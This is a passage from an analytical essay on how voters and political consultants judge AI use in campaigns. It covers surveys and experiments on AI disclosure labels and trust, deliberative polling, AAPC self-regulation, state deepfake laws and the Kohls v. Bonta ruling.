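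Researchers could collect the missing judgments without much difficulty. Consultants vote, physicians get sick and journalists read the news, so a study could randomly ask half of each group to judge a use as the person who chooses it and half to judge the same use as the person who gets it. Some consultants might rate a disclosed AI voice in an ad their firm is making, while others rate the same voice in an ad aimed at them in a race they aren't working on. Members of the public could do the same, with half of them imagining that they run a campaign for the local school board. The message, the label and the amount of human checking would have to stay fixed, or the experiment would confuse differences in role with differences in the use, as the existing surveys do.

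If consultants' approval fell nearly to the voters' level when they imagined receiving the ad, their judgment as recipients would deserve unusual attention, because they know how the ad works and would have set aside the advantage of having made it. If their approval barely changed, knowledge or values would be more likely than self-interest to explain it.

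## Whether public judgments hold up under information and deliberation

Voters' judgments may be no steadier than consultants'. In June 2025, the free-speech group FIRE (2025) published a poll in which voters wanted lawmakers to prioritize free speech online over stopping deceptive content when regulating AI in political messages. Two months later, in the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 80 percent of adults favored banning campaigns from using deepfakes in their ads. A person can hold both views if she thinks such a ban leaves real speech alone, but a legislator could cite the first poll to oppose the ban and the second to support it.

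If public judgments change with the wording of a question, or after people read a briefing or discuss the issue, rule-writers need to know which judgments to follow.

People's judgments can improve when they learn relevant facts. Suppose a voter objects to labeled AI voices because she assumes nobody notices the label, then changes her answer after learning that most listeners do. Her new answer deserves more weight because it rests on a correct belief. But if her answer changes only because a pollster writes "protecting free speech" instead of "stopping deception", she probably has no settled view, and a legislature shouldn't claim her support either way.

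The better-informed answer isn't right for every purpose, though. Campaigns play their ads to people who haven't read a briefing, so first reactions are better evidence of what an ad does to people. Someone who has spent a weekend learning about voice cloning is a poor guide to whether a cloned voice fools ordinary listeners. That person is a better guide to whether the law should allow it, because considered judgments are evidence of what people would want done.

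### What AI labels do to trust

Most Americans say campaigns should disclose their use of AI, but few can know how a label changes the way people watch an ad. Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* describes an experiment on this by the AAPC Foundation and a bipartisan group of practitioners. They made two versions of a mock ad in which a candidate for mayor promotes himself and contrasts himself with his opponent. Both versions had the same script, but one contained no AI and the other used AI to generate the candidate's voice and facial expressions.

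Different respondents watched each version with or without the sentence "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence" and recorded their reactions moment by moment. The researchers chose this wording because it was the most generic that existing state laws require.

Approval of the message fell sharply as soon as the AI label appeared, and mistrust rose even when the ad contained no AI. Viewers who saw the label paid closer attention and scrutinized the message more. Large type lowered trust, and many viewers didn't notice small type. People less familiar with technology were more likely to lose trust, which fits the link between experience with AI and acceptance of it.

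Neither Campaigns & Elections nor FiftyPlusOne, which also covered the experiment, reported how many people took part or how far approval fell. The direction of the effect is therefore clearer than how much it would matter in a real race.

The label on the ad without AI was false, but viewers who believed it reasonably distrusted the ad, because they thought someone had manipulated or generated it with AI. This part of the experiment shows that the label itself lowers trust, whether or not the synthetic face looks odd. It doesn't show that accurate labels mislead anyone. The more realistic problem is a broad law that requires the same sentence on an ad with a trivial AI edit, such as an added flag. It would be fair to object to that wording, because viewers would distrust the ad for no good reason.

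Julie Sweet of the AAPC called the result "a penalty on trust and credibility and believability", but a voter might call it useful information when the ad uses a synthetic voice. In the poll that Greenwood reported, most voters objected to such voices even with disclosure, so we would expect them to think less of an ad when they learn that it contains one. That effect needn't be a reason to drop disclosure, just as people who want restaurants to post hygiene grades don't want them taken down because a bad grade drives customers away.

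A good label would lower trust in misleading ads but not in honest ones. Suppose viewers rate their trust in an honest ad and a fabricated one at 60 out of 100 when neither has a label. A label that lowers both scores to 45 has only made viewers suspicious, while one that lowers the fabricated ad's score to 30 and the honest ad's to 58 has helped them tell the two apart. The foundation's two ads made the same claims in the same words, so comparing them can't show whether a label helps people spot a false claim.

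Labeling an attack video as AI-generated may not keep it from hurting its target. Cailin O'Connor, an epistemologist at the University of California, Irvine, said in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that people who recognize a clip as synthetic might still come away with negative feelings about the public figure in it. If she is right, voters who object to fake videos of a candidate's opponent even when the videos are labeled aren't misunderstanding what labels do.

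### How far the experiment can be trusted

The sponsor has an interest in the result. State disclosure laws bind the AAPC's members, who would find it easier to argue against broad labels if a study showed that labels do harm. Courts have already blocked two of these laws on First Amendment grounds, according to the Campaign Trend Podcast's *The Disclaimer Effect*. *Disclosed But Not Understood* (2026), the AAPC Foundation's announcement of a session on the findings, presents the study's "practitioner-led" design as a strength. Practitioners know how to make a realistic ad, but they also chose which labels to test.

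Still, researchers without political clients have found much the same thing. New York University's Center on Technology Policy showed ads from fictional candidates to about a thousand people in 2024, and Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads* reported that viewers reacted badly to AI disclaimers. Scott Brennen, one of the researchers, explained in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024) that the largest effects were among the candidate's own party. The other party's supporters already rated the ads so low that a label could hardly lower their ratings further. That matters to campaigns because, as Brennen noted, ads do more to raise money and turnout among supporters than to convert opponents.

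The penalty doesn't appear everywhere. In a test with 1,601 Americans, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) found that labeling a written message about public policy as AI-generated didn't significantly change how persuasive it was. The research company MediaScience found that labels didn't significantly harm commercial video ads on measures such as brand choice and ad liking, according to TV Technology's *Study*. Readers can weigh a policy argument without trusting whoever wrote it, and shoppers may not much care who made a commercial. Candidates use ads to ask people to trust them, which could explain why a label does more harm to those ads.

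The evidence from medicine looks more like the evidence from politics. Patient Care (2025) reported an experiment in which people were less willing to book an appointment with a physician who used AI. On a five-point scale, average willingness fell from 3.61 to 3.32 if the physician used AI for administration, and to 3.15 if the physician used it for treatment. The differences between kinds of AI weren't statistically significant, so people may react mostly to the mention of AI, which would support the consultants' complaint about generic labels. The drop in willingness also gives physicians a reason not to disclose that they use AI scribes.

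The foundation compared labeling with silence, but a campaign that stays silent may be found out. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Long, Oyewole and colleagues, 2025), a 1,500-person experiment on public health messages, found that up-front disclosure made a message less credible and that people retained 17 percent less of its information, but that it protected the credibility of the institution behind the message. Long (2025) reported that disclosure after the message hurt credibility more than disclosure with it. A campaign deciding whether to label an ad should therefore compare the harm from labeling it with the harm from being found out, multiplied by the chance of being found out.

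### What follows for people who want disclosure

If labels reduce trust, voluntary disclosure puts campaigns that disclose their use of AI at a disadvantage against rivals that don't. People who want labels therefore have a reason to want a rule that requires all campaigns to disclose.

The AAPC drew a different lesson from the foundation's research, citing it in the *Meaningful Disclosure Framework* against laws that require a label whenever a campaign uses AI. The AAPC recommends specific labels, such as "dramatization", "re-enactment" and "synthetic voice", and tells members to follow state law where it is stricter. A specific label gives viewers more information, since "synthetic voice" identifies what is artificial. But Campaigns & Elections reported no comparison between specific and generic labels, so it is still unclear whether specific ones reduce trust less or leave people better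 informed.

It is also unclear whether people still want labels once they know the side effects. The New York University experiment suggests they might, because its participants preferred labels on any use of AI to labels only on deceptive uses, even though many of them had just watched labeled ads. But they hadn't read the case against broad labels.

### Judging after hearing both sides

The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland has respondents read a briefing and rate how convincing they find arguments for and against a proposal before deciding on it. Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus used this method with 3,610 registered voters in February 2024 (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). The program repeated it with 1,202 adults in the summer of 2025 and put similar proposals to 2,509 adults in February 2026 (Program for Public Consultation, *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?*,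 2026).

| Share in favor | February 2024 | July and August 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban deepfakes in campaign ads: everyone | 84% | 80% | 82% |
| Republicans | 83% | 83% | 85% |
| Democrats | 86% | 78% | 83% |
| Require labels on publicly distributed deepfakes: everyone | 83% | 80% | 86% |
| Republicans | 83% | 83% | 89% |
| Democrats | 85% | 81% | 88% |

Both proposals had large majorities in both parties every time. In 2025, 56 percent of respondents found a counterargument convincing: that campaigns have good uses for the technology, such as showing voters a hospital that a candidate wants to build. Since 80 percent favored the ban, at least 36 percent found that argument convincing and still supported the ban.

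The case against a ban seems to have become more persuasive. Each of the two arguments against it convinced fewer than half of respondents in 2024 and more than half in 2025. Support for the ban fell by only 4 points, and part of that drop could be due to chance or to the switch from surveying registered voters to surveying all adults.

Support for regulation was also higher among people with more education. In 2025, 89 percent of people with postgraduate degrees favored labels on deepfakes, compared with 76 percent of those who had at most finished high school. For the campaign ban, the figures were 85 and 77 percent. This pattern fits Lundgren and Tallberg's finding about people who know more about AI, although education isn't the same as knowledge of AI.

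These surveys can't show how much the arguments changed respondents' views, because respondents gave their verdict only after seeing them. Comparing the waves is a weak substitute. The program took its 2026 questions from earlier surveys with briefings, but its release doesn't mention briefings or arguments in the new wave. If the 2026 respondents answered without them, support for the campaign ban is about the same whether or not people have heard the case against it, and support for labels may be a few points lower among people who have heard the arguments. Two years of news about deepfakes could also have produced or hidden differences of that size.

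The surveys also don't cover the use on which consultants and voters differ most. The briefing defined deepfakes as fakes of real people or events that "look completely real", and described campaign ads showing politicians doing or saying things they hadn't. Respondents were given no argument for a labeled voice that reads a candidate's own words with permission. Read literally, the ban might even prohibit Bobby Rush's restored voice. A legislature could rely on these results to ban invented videos of opponents, but it would need to ask the public again about candidates' own voices.

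### Talking it over

Reading arguments on one's own is different from having to answer other people. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample and give the participants balanced briefings. The participants then discuss the issue in small groups and question experts, after which the researchers survey them again. A citizens' jury is smaller, usually lasts longer, and ends with a verdict or recommendations.

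In 2023, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta held a forum on AI chatbots with more than 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. After deliberating, most participants accepted human-like chatbots as long as users are informed. Many campaign consultants similarly accept an imitation once the audience knows about it. But the participants were judging assistants that people choose to use, so they might have been stricter about a machine that calls on behalf of a candidate.

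In 2019, two British citizens' juries of 18 members each spent five days considering a different trade-off, between AI systems that were more accurate and systems that could better explain their decisions. Jurors favored accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to transplant patients. They valued explanation at least as much as accuracy for shortlisting job applicants and choosing offenders for a rehabilitation program. Some said an explanation helps a rejected applicant do better next time, whereas a stroke patient mostly needs the right diagnosis.

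The jurors' answers on medicine can be reconciled with those of the hospital patients surveyed by Busch and colleagues, most of whom wanted physicians to lead decisions even if accuracy fell slightly. A patient can want a doctor in charge and still want that doctor to use the most accurate tool. The juries' answers suggest that people who have time to think make distinctions between uses that a general question about "AI" would miss. That is a reason to take public judgment seriously, but it isn't evidence that deliberation brings the public closer to practitioners. To show that, researchers would need to ask doctors and recruiters the same questions and know what the jurors thought before they deliberated.

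Before-and-after figures can hide how many people changed their minds. If support for a ban falls from 80 to 76 percent, perhaps only 4 people in 100 switched. Or 13 may have turned against the ban while 9 came around to it, in which case 22 switched and the original majority was much less settled than it looked. Readers can tell these cases apart if researchers publish how many people switched in each direction. Researchers also need a comparison group that answers both surveys without deliberating, since the news may change opinions in the meantime. Juries are too small for precise percentages, because one juror in a group of 18 accounts for almost 6 percentage points.

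The rest of the public also hasn't deliberated, so a voter who still dislikes cloned voices may not care that 18 strangers came to accept them. The Canadian project in the *Gen(Z)AI Online Participation Report* found a sensible way to partly address this problem. Young people worked with experts at four forums between November 2025 and April 2026. The organizers then published the young people's recommendations online, where other young people and AI experts could comment and vote. Votes like these show whether the participants' conclusions persuade people who didn't attend the forums. They should be counted separately for young people and experts so that the two groups can be compared.

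### What people mean by support

Even a stable answer can be misread. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (Mathur, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 200 American adults in April 2026 about chatbots and robots that respond to people's feelings and social situations. The scenarios included an agent that notices when someone is overwhelmed with work and suggests a break, and a hospital agent that monitors a patient's emotional state and alerts the care team to distress.

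Participants rated twelve such scenarios on whether they would seek out the service for themselves, whether they would actively avoid it, and whether they would be glad it existed for others who wanted it. They were far more likely to support the service for others than to want it for themselves. The same people could therefore seem enthusiastic or reluctant, depending on which answer a newspaper reported.

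Mathur and colleagues pointed out that people who wouldn't seek out a service may not need it. Someone whose parents are young and healthy has little use for a robot that detects falls. The question about avoidance is a better measure of rejection. Participants were also told to assume that the agent performed at least as well as an average human, so doubts about competence shouldn't explain much of the gap. The sample was small and came from a paid online panel, but the distinction between not seeking out a service and avoiding it would matter even if the gap were smaller.

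People who write rules usually need to know what the public thinks others should be allowed to do, rather than what each person wants for themselves. A voter who would never talk to Clark Dean's chatbot may be glad that her neighbor can, and her own lack of interest is no reason to ban it. This distinction is harder to draw for a television ad, because viewers can't opt out of it. Pollsters studying campaign AI asked whether a use was "acceptable", which might mean "I don't mind it" or "campaigns should be free to do it". They could ask about both, and the answers might be quite different for chatbots.

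### Who writes the briefing

Critics of deliberative exercises often object, reasonably, that organizers can get the answer they want by choosing what participants read. An organizer who opens with a fake video of a candidate confessing to a crime will probably get a different result from one who opens with the story of a man recovering his voice after cancer.

The Program for Public Consultation has experts on each side review its text, and it publishes the full questionnaire so critics can check it. The section on the campaign ban tilts slightly toward supporters, who get an explicit rebuttal after opponents argue that defamation law already covers fake videos. Opponents never get a similar rebuttal, though they do have the last word. The lack of any case for labeled, authorized voices seems more serious, because a reviewer who looks only for errors in the arguments may not notice a missing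 one.

The organizers also have a stake in finding that the public is sensible and united, because the program aims to bring the public into policymaking and its partner, Voice of the People, wants citizens to have more influence. For the 2026 series, the program deliberately chose policies that had won support from both Republicans and Democrats in its earlier surveys. The series is therefore good evidence that this support has lasted, but weak evidence of how often the two groups agree in general.

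The objection also applies to ordinary polls, whose respondents have already been influenced by the news, their friends and the campaigns themselves, without anyone checking that information for balance. To address this, researchers could vary the briefing by randomly assigning participants to a text by the AAPC, one by a group that campaigns against deepfakes, or one that both had agreed on. If support for a ban ranged only from 78 to 82 percent across the three groups, the choice of briefing would hardly matter. A range of 50 to 85 percent would show a legislature that a rule based on these judgments would depend largely on who wrote the briefing.

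### Whether practitioners have faced the same test

Critics of public opinion rarely ask whether practitioners' opinions would hold up after a briefing. The AAPC's member surveys were ordinary polls. The AAPC Foundation's *2024 AI Member Survey Executive Summary* (2025) reports that the 2025 survey added 15 in-depth interviews, which can bring out people's reasons, and thanks Microsoft for its sponsorship. Consultants' ethical views changed little between 2025 and 2026, but that shows only that the views were stable while nobody challenged them. Consultants constantly test their ads, but those tests measure what persuades voters, not what is acceptable.

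One piece of evidence suggests that new information can shift the profession's official position. In 2025 the foundation reported a consensus among members that campaigns need to disclose generative content. The later framework, which draws on the disclaimer experiment, has a narrower rule. Under it, a campaign need not disclose a cloned voice that reads the candidate's own approved script with the candidate's consent, although voters overwhelmingly reject undisclosed voices of this kind.

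The framework may also be more permissive than the AAPC's own members. It makes disclosure optional when content illustrates a claim for which the campaign has independent evidence. A printed quote is presumably evidence that the candidate said the words, so the framework seems to allow undisclosed synthetic audio of the quote, which most consultants consider unethical. The framework isn't entirely clear on this, because one of its worked examples calls for a "re-enactment" label on a re-created town hall even though the event is well documented.

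The association may have good reasons for its position, and the experiment is relevant to it. But the profession changed its position after an experiment that its own foundation ran. If it matters who wrote the briefing when a voter changes their mind after reading it, the source of this evidence matters too. The foundation presented the findings on March 25, 2026, ten days after the member survey closed, so many of the consultants surveyed probably hadn't seen them.

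A fair comparison would start by telling both groups the results of a listener test. Consultants would also read why most voters object to synthetic voices even when they are labeled, and voters would read how a generic label can damage an honest ad. The consultants, rather than the voters, might then change their minds.

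## Whether professions can regulate themselves or need law

Whichever group's judgment counts for more, someone has to turn it into rules for campaigns. Consultants disagree about who that should be. In the 2026 AAPC survey, 44 percent preferred government and 49 percent preferred some form of self-regulation. The 49 percent is made up of 33 percent who chose industry organizations like the AAPC itself, 12 percent who chose campaigns or consultants, and 4 percent who chose technology companies.

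Democratic consultants preferred government regulation to self-regulation by 59 to 40 percent, while Republicans preferred self-regulation by 57 to 31. A year earlier, Democrats had favored government regulation by 63 to 28. Their support for self-regulation may be growing, but the survey included roughly a hundred Democrats, so a change of that size could be due to chance.

Who should set the standards is a separate question from whether the law should do more. Two thirds of consultants, including 82 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans, wanted more government regulation of AI in campaigns. Overall, 25 percent wanted much stricter rules and 42 percent wanted some additional ones. Yet fewer than a third of Republican consultants wanted government in charge of standards. These answers are compatible if the profession writes the standards and the state punishes people who ignore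 them. One Democratic consultant wanted stricter rules partly to "weed out bad actors and provide enforcement".

Consultants and the public are much closer on regulation than on which uses are acceptable. Democratic consultants support more regulation about as much as Democrats in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's Georgia poll do, while support among Republican consultants is about 13 points lower than among the poll's Republicans. The gap on disclosed candidate audio is 40 points. The comparison is loose because the poll covered one state and AI in general, but the two groups clearly lean the same way.

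Consultants and voters who want more regulation might still want different laws. 74 percent of Americans told Verasight that campaigns should always have to disclose AI-written messages, while 10 percent wanted disclosure only for images, video or audio, and 8 percent only for misleading content. Fewer than 4 percent opposed any requirement. Several consultants who wanted more regulation asked for something narrower, such as rules against deepfakes meant to fool people. A legislature that banned those deepfakes could say it had given both groups more regulation, but most voters would still not have the labels they wanted.

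Competition could explain why consultants want a law against things they could choose not to do. Suppose 100 campaigns are running, two in each of 50 races. An undisclosed fake gains a campaign 2 units, takes 2 units from its rival, and sets every campaign back 0.05 units by reducing public trust. A campaign that makes one ends up 1.95 units better off than if it hadn't, whatever its rival does. If all 100 make one, the gains cancel out within each race and every campaign loses 5 units. A consultant in that position could make fakes and sincerely want the state to ban them.

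In *Self-Regulation Won't Prevent Problematic Political Uses of Generative AI*, University of Texas researchers Woolley and Trauthig (2024) reported on interviews with people who build and use campaign AI. Many felt they had to use the technology for fear of falling behind competitors. A Democratic consultant had little faith in other vendors' ethics because "all they care about is making money".

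But my example assumes that a fake wins more votes than it loses. If voters reliably punished campaigns that deceived them, consultants would have a selfish reason to avoid deception, and there would be little need for a law or a code.

### Whether voters punish deception

Jungherr and colleagues tested this in two experiments in June 2024, after surveying Americans to have them rate fifteen campaign uses of AI. In the first experiment, 1,985 people read about campaigns using AI to deceive, read about campaigns using it for outreach or internal operations, or read nothing. Those who read about deception were more worried than the others and more likely to see a violation of campaign norms, but they did not rate the political parties significantly lower.

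That experiment didn't attribute the deception to either party, so the researchers ran another with 4,451 people, split about evenly among Democrats, Republicans and independents. Some read about deceptive AI use by a Democratic candidate, some read about a Republican candidate, and a control group read nothing. Partisans recognized that their own side had broken a norm but rated their party no lower. Independents didn't rate either party lower. Equivalence tests, which check whether an effect is small enough to ignore rather than just too small to detect, showed no substantial change in any group.

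People's views of AI did change. In the first experiment, 29 percent of the control group supported a complete stop to AI development and use, compared with 38 percent of those who had read about deception. With about 500 people in each group, the true difference is probably between 3 and 15 points. People who read about deception also felt less in control of their own lives. In the second experiment, Democrats became more supportive of a halt regardless of which party was responsible for the deception.

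So the responsible party seems to lose little, while everyone else who uses AI faces a more hostile public. This resembles the shared harm in my example, and it gives honest consultants a reason to want rules for dishonest ones. But the hostility may not lead to law. Jungherr and colleagues point to gun control, where legislators have not acted despite strong public concern.

However, the experiments measured how people felt about parties, not whether they would vote for the candidate who used the fake. A party has thousands of candidates, and one fake video is a weak reason to change one's mind about all of them. A voter could rate the Republican Party the same as before and still decide that this candidate is a liar.

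When Verasight asked about candidates, 45 percent of Americans said that a campaign's use of AI would make them less likely to support its candidate, and more than half of that group said "much less likely". Forty-four percent said it would make no difference, and 11 percent said it would make them more likely to support the candidate. The question didn't mention deception, so a fake might provoke an even stronger reaction.

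But it asked people to predict their own behavior without naming a party or an opponent. A Democrat who would never vote for a particular Republican can truthfully say that AI makes her less likely to do so, but this doesn't lose him a vote. A loyal supporter can say the same and still vote for him because she thinks the alternative is worse.

### Disapproval that campaigns may not notice

A more recent experiment did find a penalty for the organization behind the AI. For *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), Jungherr and Rauchfleisch recruited 1,800 people in each of two countries, the United States and the United Kingdom, in February and March. Each participant named a political issue that mattered to them, then read about outreach from a campaign whose position differed from theirs. The outreach came from either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and aimed either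 to inform or to persuade.

| Effect of using a chatbot instead of a person, on seven-point scales | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptability of the outreach | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| Negative views of the organization behind it | +0.55 | +0.48 |
| Intention to avoid campaign contact in future | +0.38 | +0.50 |
| Feeling that the outreach threatens one's freedom | +0.19 | +0.27 |
| Willingness to take part | No significant change | No significant change |

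The first two effects are moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations. For comparison, trying to persuade people instead of informing them worsened views of the organization by 0.38 points in the United States and 0.40 in the United Kingdom. Using a chatbot therefore worsened views of the organization somewhat more than trying to change people's minds, which is the purpose of a campaign.

People did not react especially badly to a chatbot that tries to persuade, although the researchers had expected them to. In the United States, the penalties for using a chatbot and for trying to persuade roughly added up. In the United Kingdom, several of the combined penalties were smaller than the sum of the separate ones. Perhaps someone who already dislikes being persuaded has little goodwill left to lose.

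Participants were about as willing to talk to the chatbot as to a person, so a campaign that judges its bot by how many people reply would see no sign that they disapprove. The harm might appear later, when they ignore the next message, which could come from a different campaign.

This organization suffered when the parties in the 2024 experiments didn't, perhaps because participants already had opinions about Democrats and Republicans. They knew almost nothing about the organization except that it disagreed with them and, in some cases, used a chatbot. If so, voters' disapproval would restrain unfamiliar candidates and groups more than well-known ones. This is only a guess, because the studies also differed in what the AI did.

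None of these studies counted votes. Disapproval loses a candidate votes only if voters learn about the AI, remember it, and care about it more than whatever else separates the candidates. Suppose that 45 percent of voters are less likely to support a candidate who uses AI, 30 percent of those find out, and 5 percent of those who find out switch to the opponent. The candidate loses about 0.7 percent of voters, which reduces the margin by about 1.4 points. That would change the result of a close race but not of most others. I made up the 30 and the 5, and the real figures could be much higher or lower. Brumfiel (September 2026) reported in *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere* that it was still unclear whether such ads would even affect turnout.

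Because AI labels lower trust, voters may disapprove mainly of campaigns that admit to using AI, which would give other campaigns a reason not to disclose their use.

### What campaigns disclose in practice

Many campaigns do seem to keep quiet about using AI. In Anchor Change's small survey, only 12 percent of respondents who used AI for content that voters see always disclosed it. A third of all respondents had no AI policy, so their staff had no written rule about what to disclose or which tools could handle voters' personal data. In the companion poll, 57 percent of likely voters called disclosure of AI-generated content very important.

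Sixty percent of the professionals were very or somewhat concerned about a negative reaction from voters when asked directly. But when they chose their top concerns about AI, only 27 percent included voter backlash, which ranked second to last, while three quarters included inaccurate or misleading output.

According to Anchor Change's *The partisan divide in campaign AI use*, 32 percent of Democrats and 10 percent of Republicans had a formal AI policy, while 21 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans had no policy at all. These percentages fit a sample of about 28 Democrats and 31 Republicans, which would mean only nine Democrats and three Republicans had a formal policy. The gap in having no policy is less likely to be due to chance, but respondents volunteered for the survey and may not resemble other campaign staff.

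The ads themselves are better evidence. The Wesleyan Media Project (2026), a university group that tracks political advertising, looked for ads made at least partly with AI. By mid-October it had found 220, and advertisers had spent at least $137 million on them, according to *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026). More than 70 percent of the ads didn't disclose the AI, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026).

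The true share of AI ads without disclosure is probably higher, because researchers can easily recognize an ad that carries an AI label but may miss an unlabeled one that looks real. But some of the unlabeled ads used AI only for things like replacing stock footage, which few consultants would think needed a label.

Deck (2026) reported after the election, in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, that this total was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. That implies campaigns spent at most about $62,000 in 2024, so the multiple mostly reflects how little they had spent before. Still, advertisers presumably wouldn't have spent $187 million if they had expected voters to punish them heavily for it.

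About 90 percent of the AI ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. That makes a strict law harder to pass, because Republican legislators could see it as a restriction on their own side. It is also a problem for a voluntary code, because Democratic consultants who followed one would be holding back while their opponents ran most of the AI ads.

Many of the undisclosed ads were legal. Higginbotham (2026) reported in *No disclosure rules for AI ads in Kansas, Missouri* that AI ads ran in races including the Kansas Senate contest and one for a Missouri House seat, and that neither state requires disclosure. In *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, political scientists Ridout and Franz (2026) linked the lack of disclosure to the patchwork of state laws.

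New York has a law, but Bruce Blakeman's campaign for governor still ran an ad in which AI versions of Governor Kathy Hochul and Mayor Zohran Mamdani walk through a park. The ad identifies its funder in small text but doesn't mention AI, Goldin reported. The state Democratic Party complained to the Board of Elections in August. Oregon was still investigating Jonathan Lockwood's videos after he lost the May congressional primary he made them for. OPB (2026) called him a test case for the state's law, which was already two years old.

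### What the profession's code requires

The AAPC has had a rule against deepfakes since 2023, longer than most states have. But none of the ten pledges in its code of ethics, which members sign every year, mentions AI. Members promise to "refrain from false or misleading attacks on an opponent", to document their criticisms accurately, and to be honest with the news media. They make no equally specific promise to tell voters the truth about their own candidate. Someone who objects to a fake video that flatters a member's client would have to rely on a vaguer pledge, such as the one not to "corrupt or degrade the practice of political consulting".

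In 2023 the board of the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC), which had equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, voted unanimously that deepfakes violate the association's code (AAPC, 2023). The AAPC's *Policy Statement on Generative AI* (2023) defined deepfakes as realistic synthetic media based on a person's likeness, voice or image and "intended to lead voters to deceptive conclusions". It excluded ads that use them from the association's awards and urged broadcasters and platforms to refuse such ads. The policy prohibits deepfakes even when they are labeled, so it is stricter than a typical state law, which allows labeled ones.

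The definition leaves room for argument, however, because it depends on the maker's intent. The people who made the Schumer video could say they wanted viewers to reach an accurate conclusion, since he did say the words.

Enforcement is the weaker part. Anyone may complain, but the AAPC can discipline only its active members, and complaints must arrive within 180 days. The association says it "is not an investigative body" and generally won't ask for more information if a complaint lacks detail. It describes the main purpose of discipline as educational. It won't comment on what its ethics committee is doing, and it decides whether to publish the result.

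The AAPC doesn't appear to have announced a sanction against anyone over a deepfake. It may have reprimanded members privately, but a secret reprimand can't deter consultants who never hear of it or give voters a reason to trust the profession. The consultant who judged the association's Pollie awards saw AI-falsified videos of opponents three years after the board had made deepfakes ineligible. Judges may have rejected those entries, but the people who submitted them evidently weren't very worried about the rule.

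In January 2024, political consultant Steve Kramer arranged robocalls that used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice to discourage Democrats from voting in New Hampshire's primary. The American Association of Political Consultants condemned the calls and told the industry to follow its code. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million. A professional association has nothing like that power, especially over people who aren't members. But the law wasn't fully effective either, since a New Hampshire jury later acquitted Kramer of criminal charges.

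Most consultants probably rely on informal standards more than on the written code. Many of the people Woolley and Trauthig interviewed described an unwritten agreement not to use AI to spread false content, mislead people about how to vote, or hide from people that they were talking to a machine. These norms are sensible, and voters would probably choose them too. But the interviewees said they could bend the norms and would when necessary. They also disagreed about what the norms covered. Some were excited about avatars that could speak for a busy candidate, while others called them misleading.

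Woolley and Trauthig concluded that self-regulation wouldn't stop malicious uses of AI. Their evidence is partly indirect, since none of the interviewees admitted to such uses and most were worried about what their opponents might do. That suspicion is enough to weaken a voluntary norm even if it is unfounded, because a consultant who expects a rival to use a fake has less reason to hold back.

The AAPC could fix some of this without new law. If it published its rulings with names removed, members would learn where the limits are. If broadcasters accepted its standard, as it asked them to, a consultant who ignored the code would have more trouble getting an ad on the air. But federal law generally forbids broadcast stations from censoring a legally qualified candidate's own ads, so this approach would work mainly for ads from outside groups and for platforms that set their own rules.

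### What state laws cover

By June 2026, more than 30 states had laws covering AI-generated media in political ads, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a guide by the law firm Wiley. Most commonly, these laws require a clear label that viewers can see or hear. Colorado and Washington also require a label in the file's metadata, which software can read. Other states prohibit some deepfakes outright.

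The laws also differ in what triggers them. When 26 states had such laws, the AAPC noted that some depend on whether a message is deceptive, others on whether the person shown has authorized the use of their likeness, and a few on the technology itself. The table gives a simplified version of each approach.

| Ad | Rule against deception | Rule against unauthorized likeness | Rule on any use of AI |
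|---|---|---|---|
| An opponent says invented words | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| An opponent's AI double speaks his real words (the Schumer video) | Arguable | Covered | Covered |
| A man endorses a candidate in his own restored voice, and tells viewers so (Bobby Rush) | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| AI adds a flag to the background | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

Consultants would object least to the first approach, which is close to their own code. Voters object to more uses. Most reject even a synthetic version of the campaign's own candidate, which is authorized and not necessarily deceptive. Only the broadest rule would cover that use, and it would also require a warning on an image of the flag.

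The AAPC's *A Practical Guide for Campaigns Navigating Synthetic Media Laws* calls the differing state laws a "costly and confusing patchwork". The complaint is fair for a firm that works in a dozen states, but it supports having one clear national rule as much as it supports having fewer rules. Congress hasn't passed a national rule.

The advocacy group Public Citizen asked the Federal Election Commission to apply an existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation to deepfakes, and in August 2023 the commission voted unanimously to invite comments. It received more than 2,000, from members of Congress, party committees, advocacy groups and individual citizens, according to Cooksey, the Republican who chaired the commission in 2024. The commission declined to write a new regulation and instead issued guidance that the existing ban applies whatever technology a campaign uses. *Artificial Intelligence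 in Political Campaigns* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) reports that Cooksey doubted the commission had the legal authority to write a regulation and preferred to judge cases one at a time, while his Democratic colleague Ellen Weintraub thought it could have finished a rule before the 2024 election if it had moved faster.

### What the courts allow

The First Amendment limits a state's power to restrict AI uses that voters disapprove of. The leading case is *Kohls v. Bonta*. In July 2024, Christopher Kohls posted a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign ad in which an AI copy of her voice mocked her own candidacy. Governor Gavin Newsom of California said such videos should be illegal. In September he signed several bills on election deepfakes, and Kohls sued.

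One of the new laws, AB 2839, banned maliciously distributing materially deceptive content about a candidate in the 120 days before an election if it was likely to damage the candidate's reputation or chances. Anyone who received the content could sue. The law allowed parody only if it carried a label in letters at least as large as the largest other text in the video.

Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law in October 2024. Because the law singled out speech for its content, he applied strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that a law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. He accepted that California had a compelling interest in honest elections, but he thought it had less restrictive options, such as existing defamation laws and other people's freedom to answer a false video with a true one. He called the law "a hammer instead of a scalpel". He also rejected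 the required label because it would have filled the whole screen of Kohls's video. He struck the law down in August 2025.

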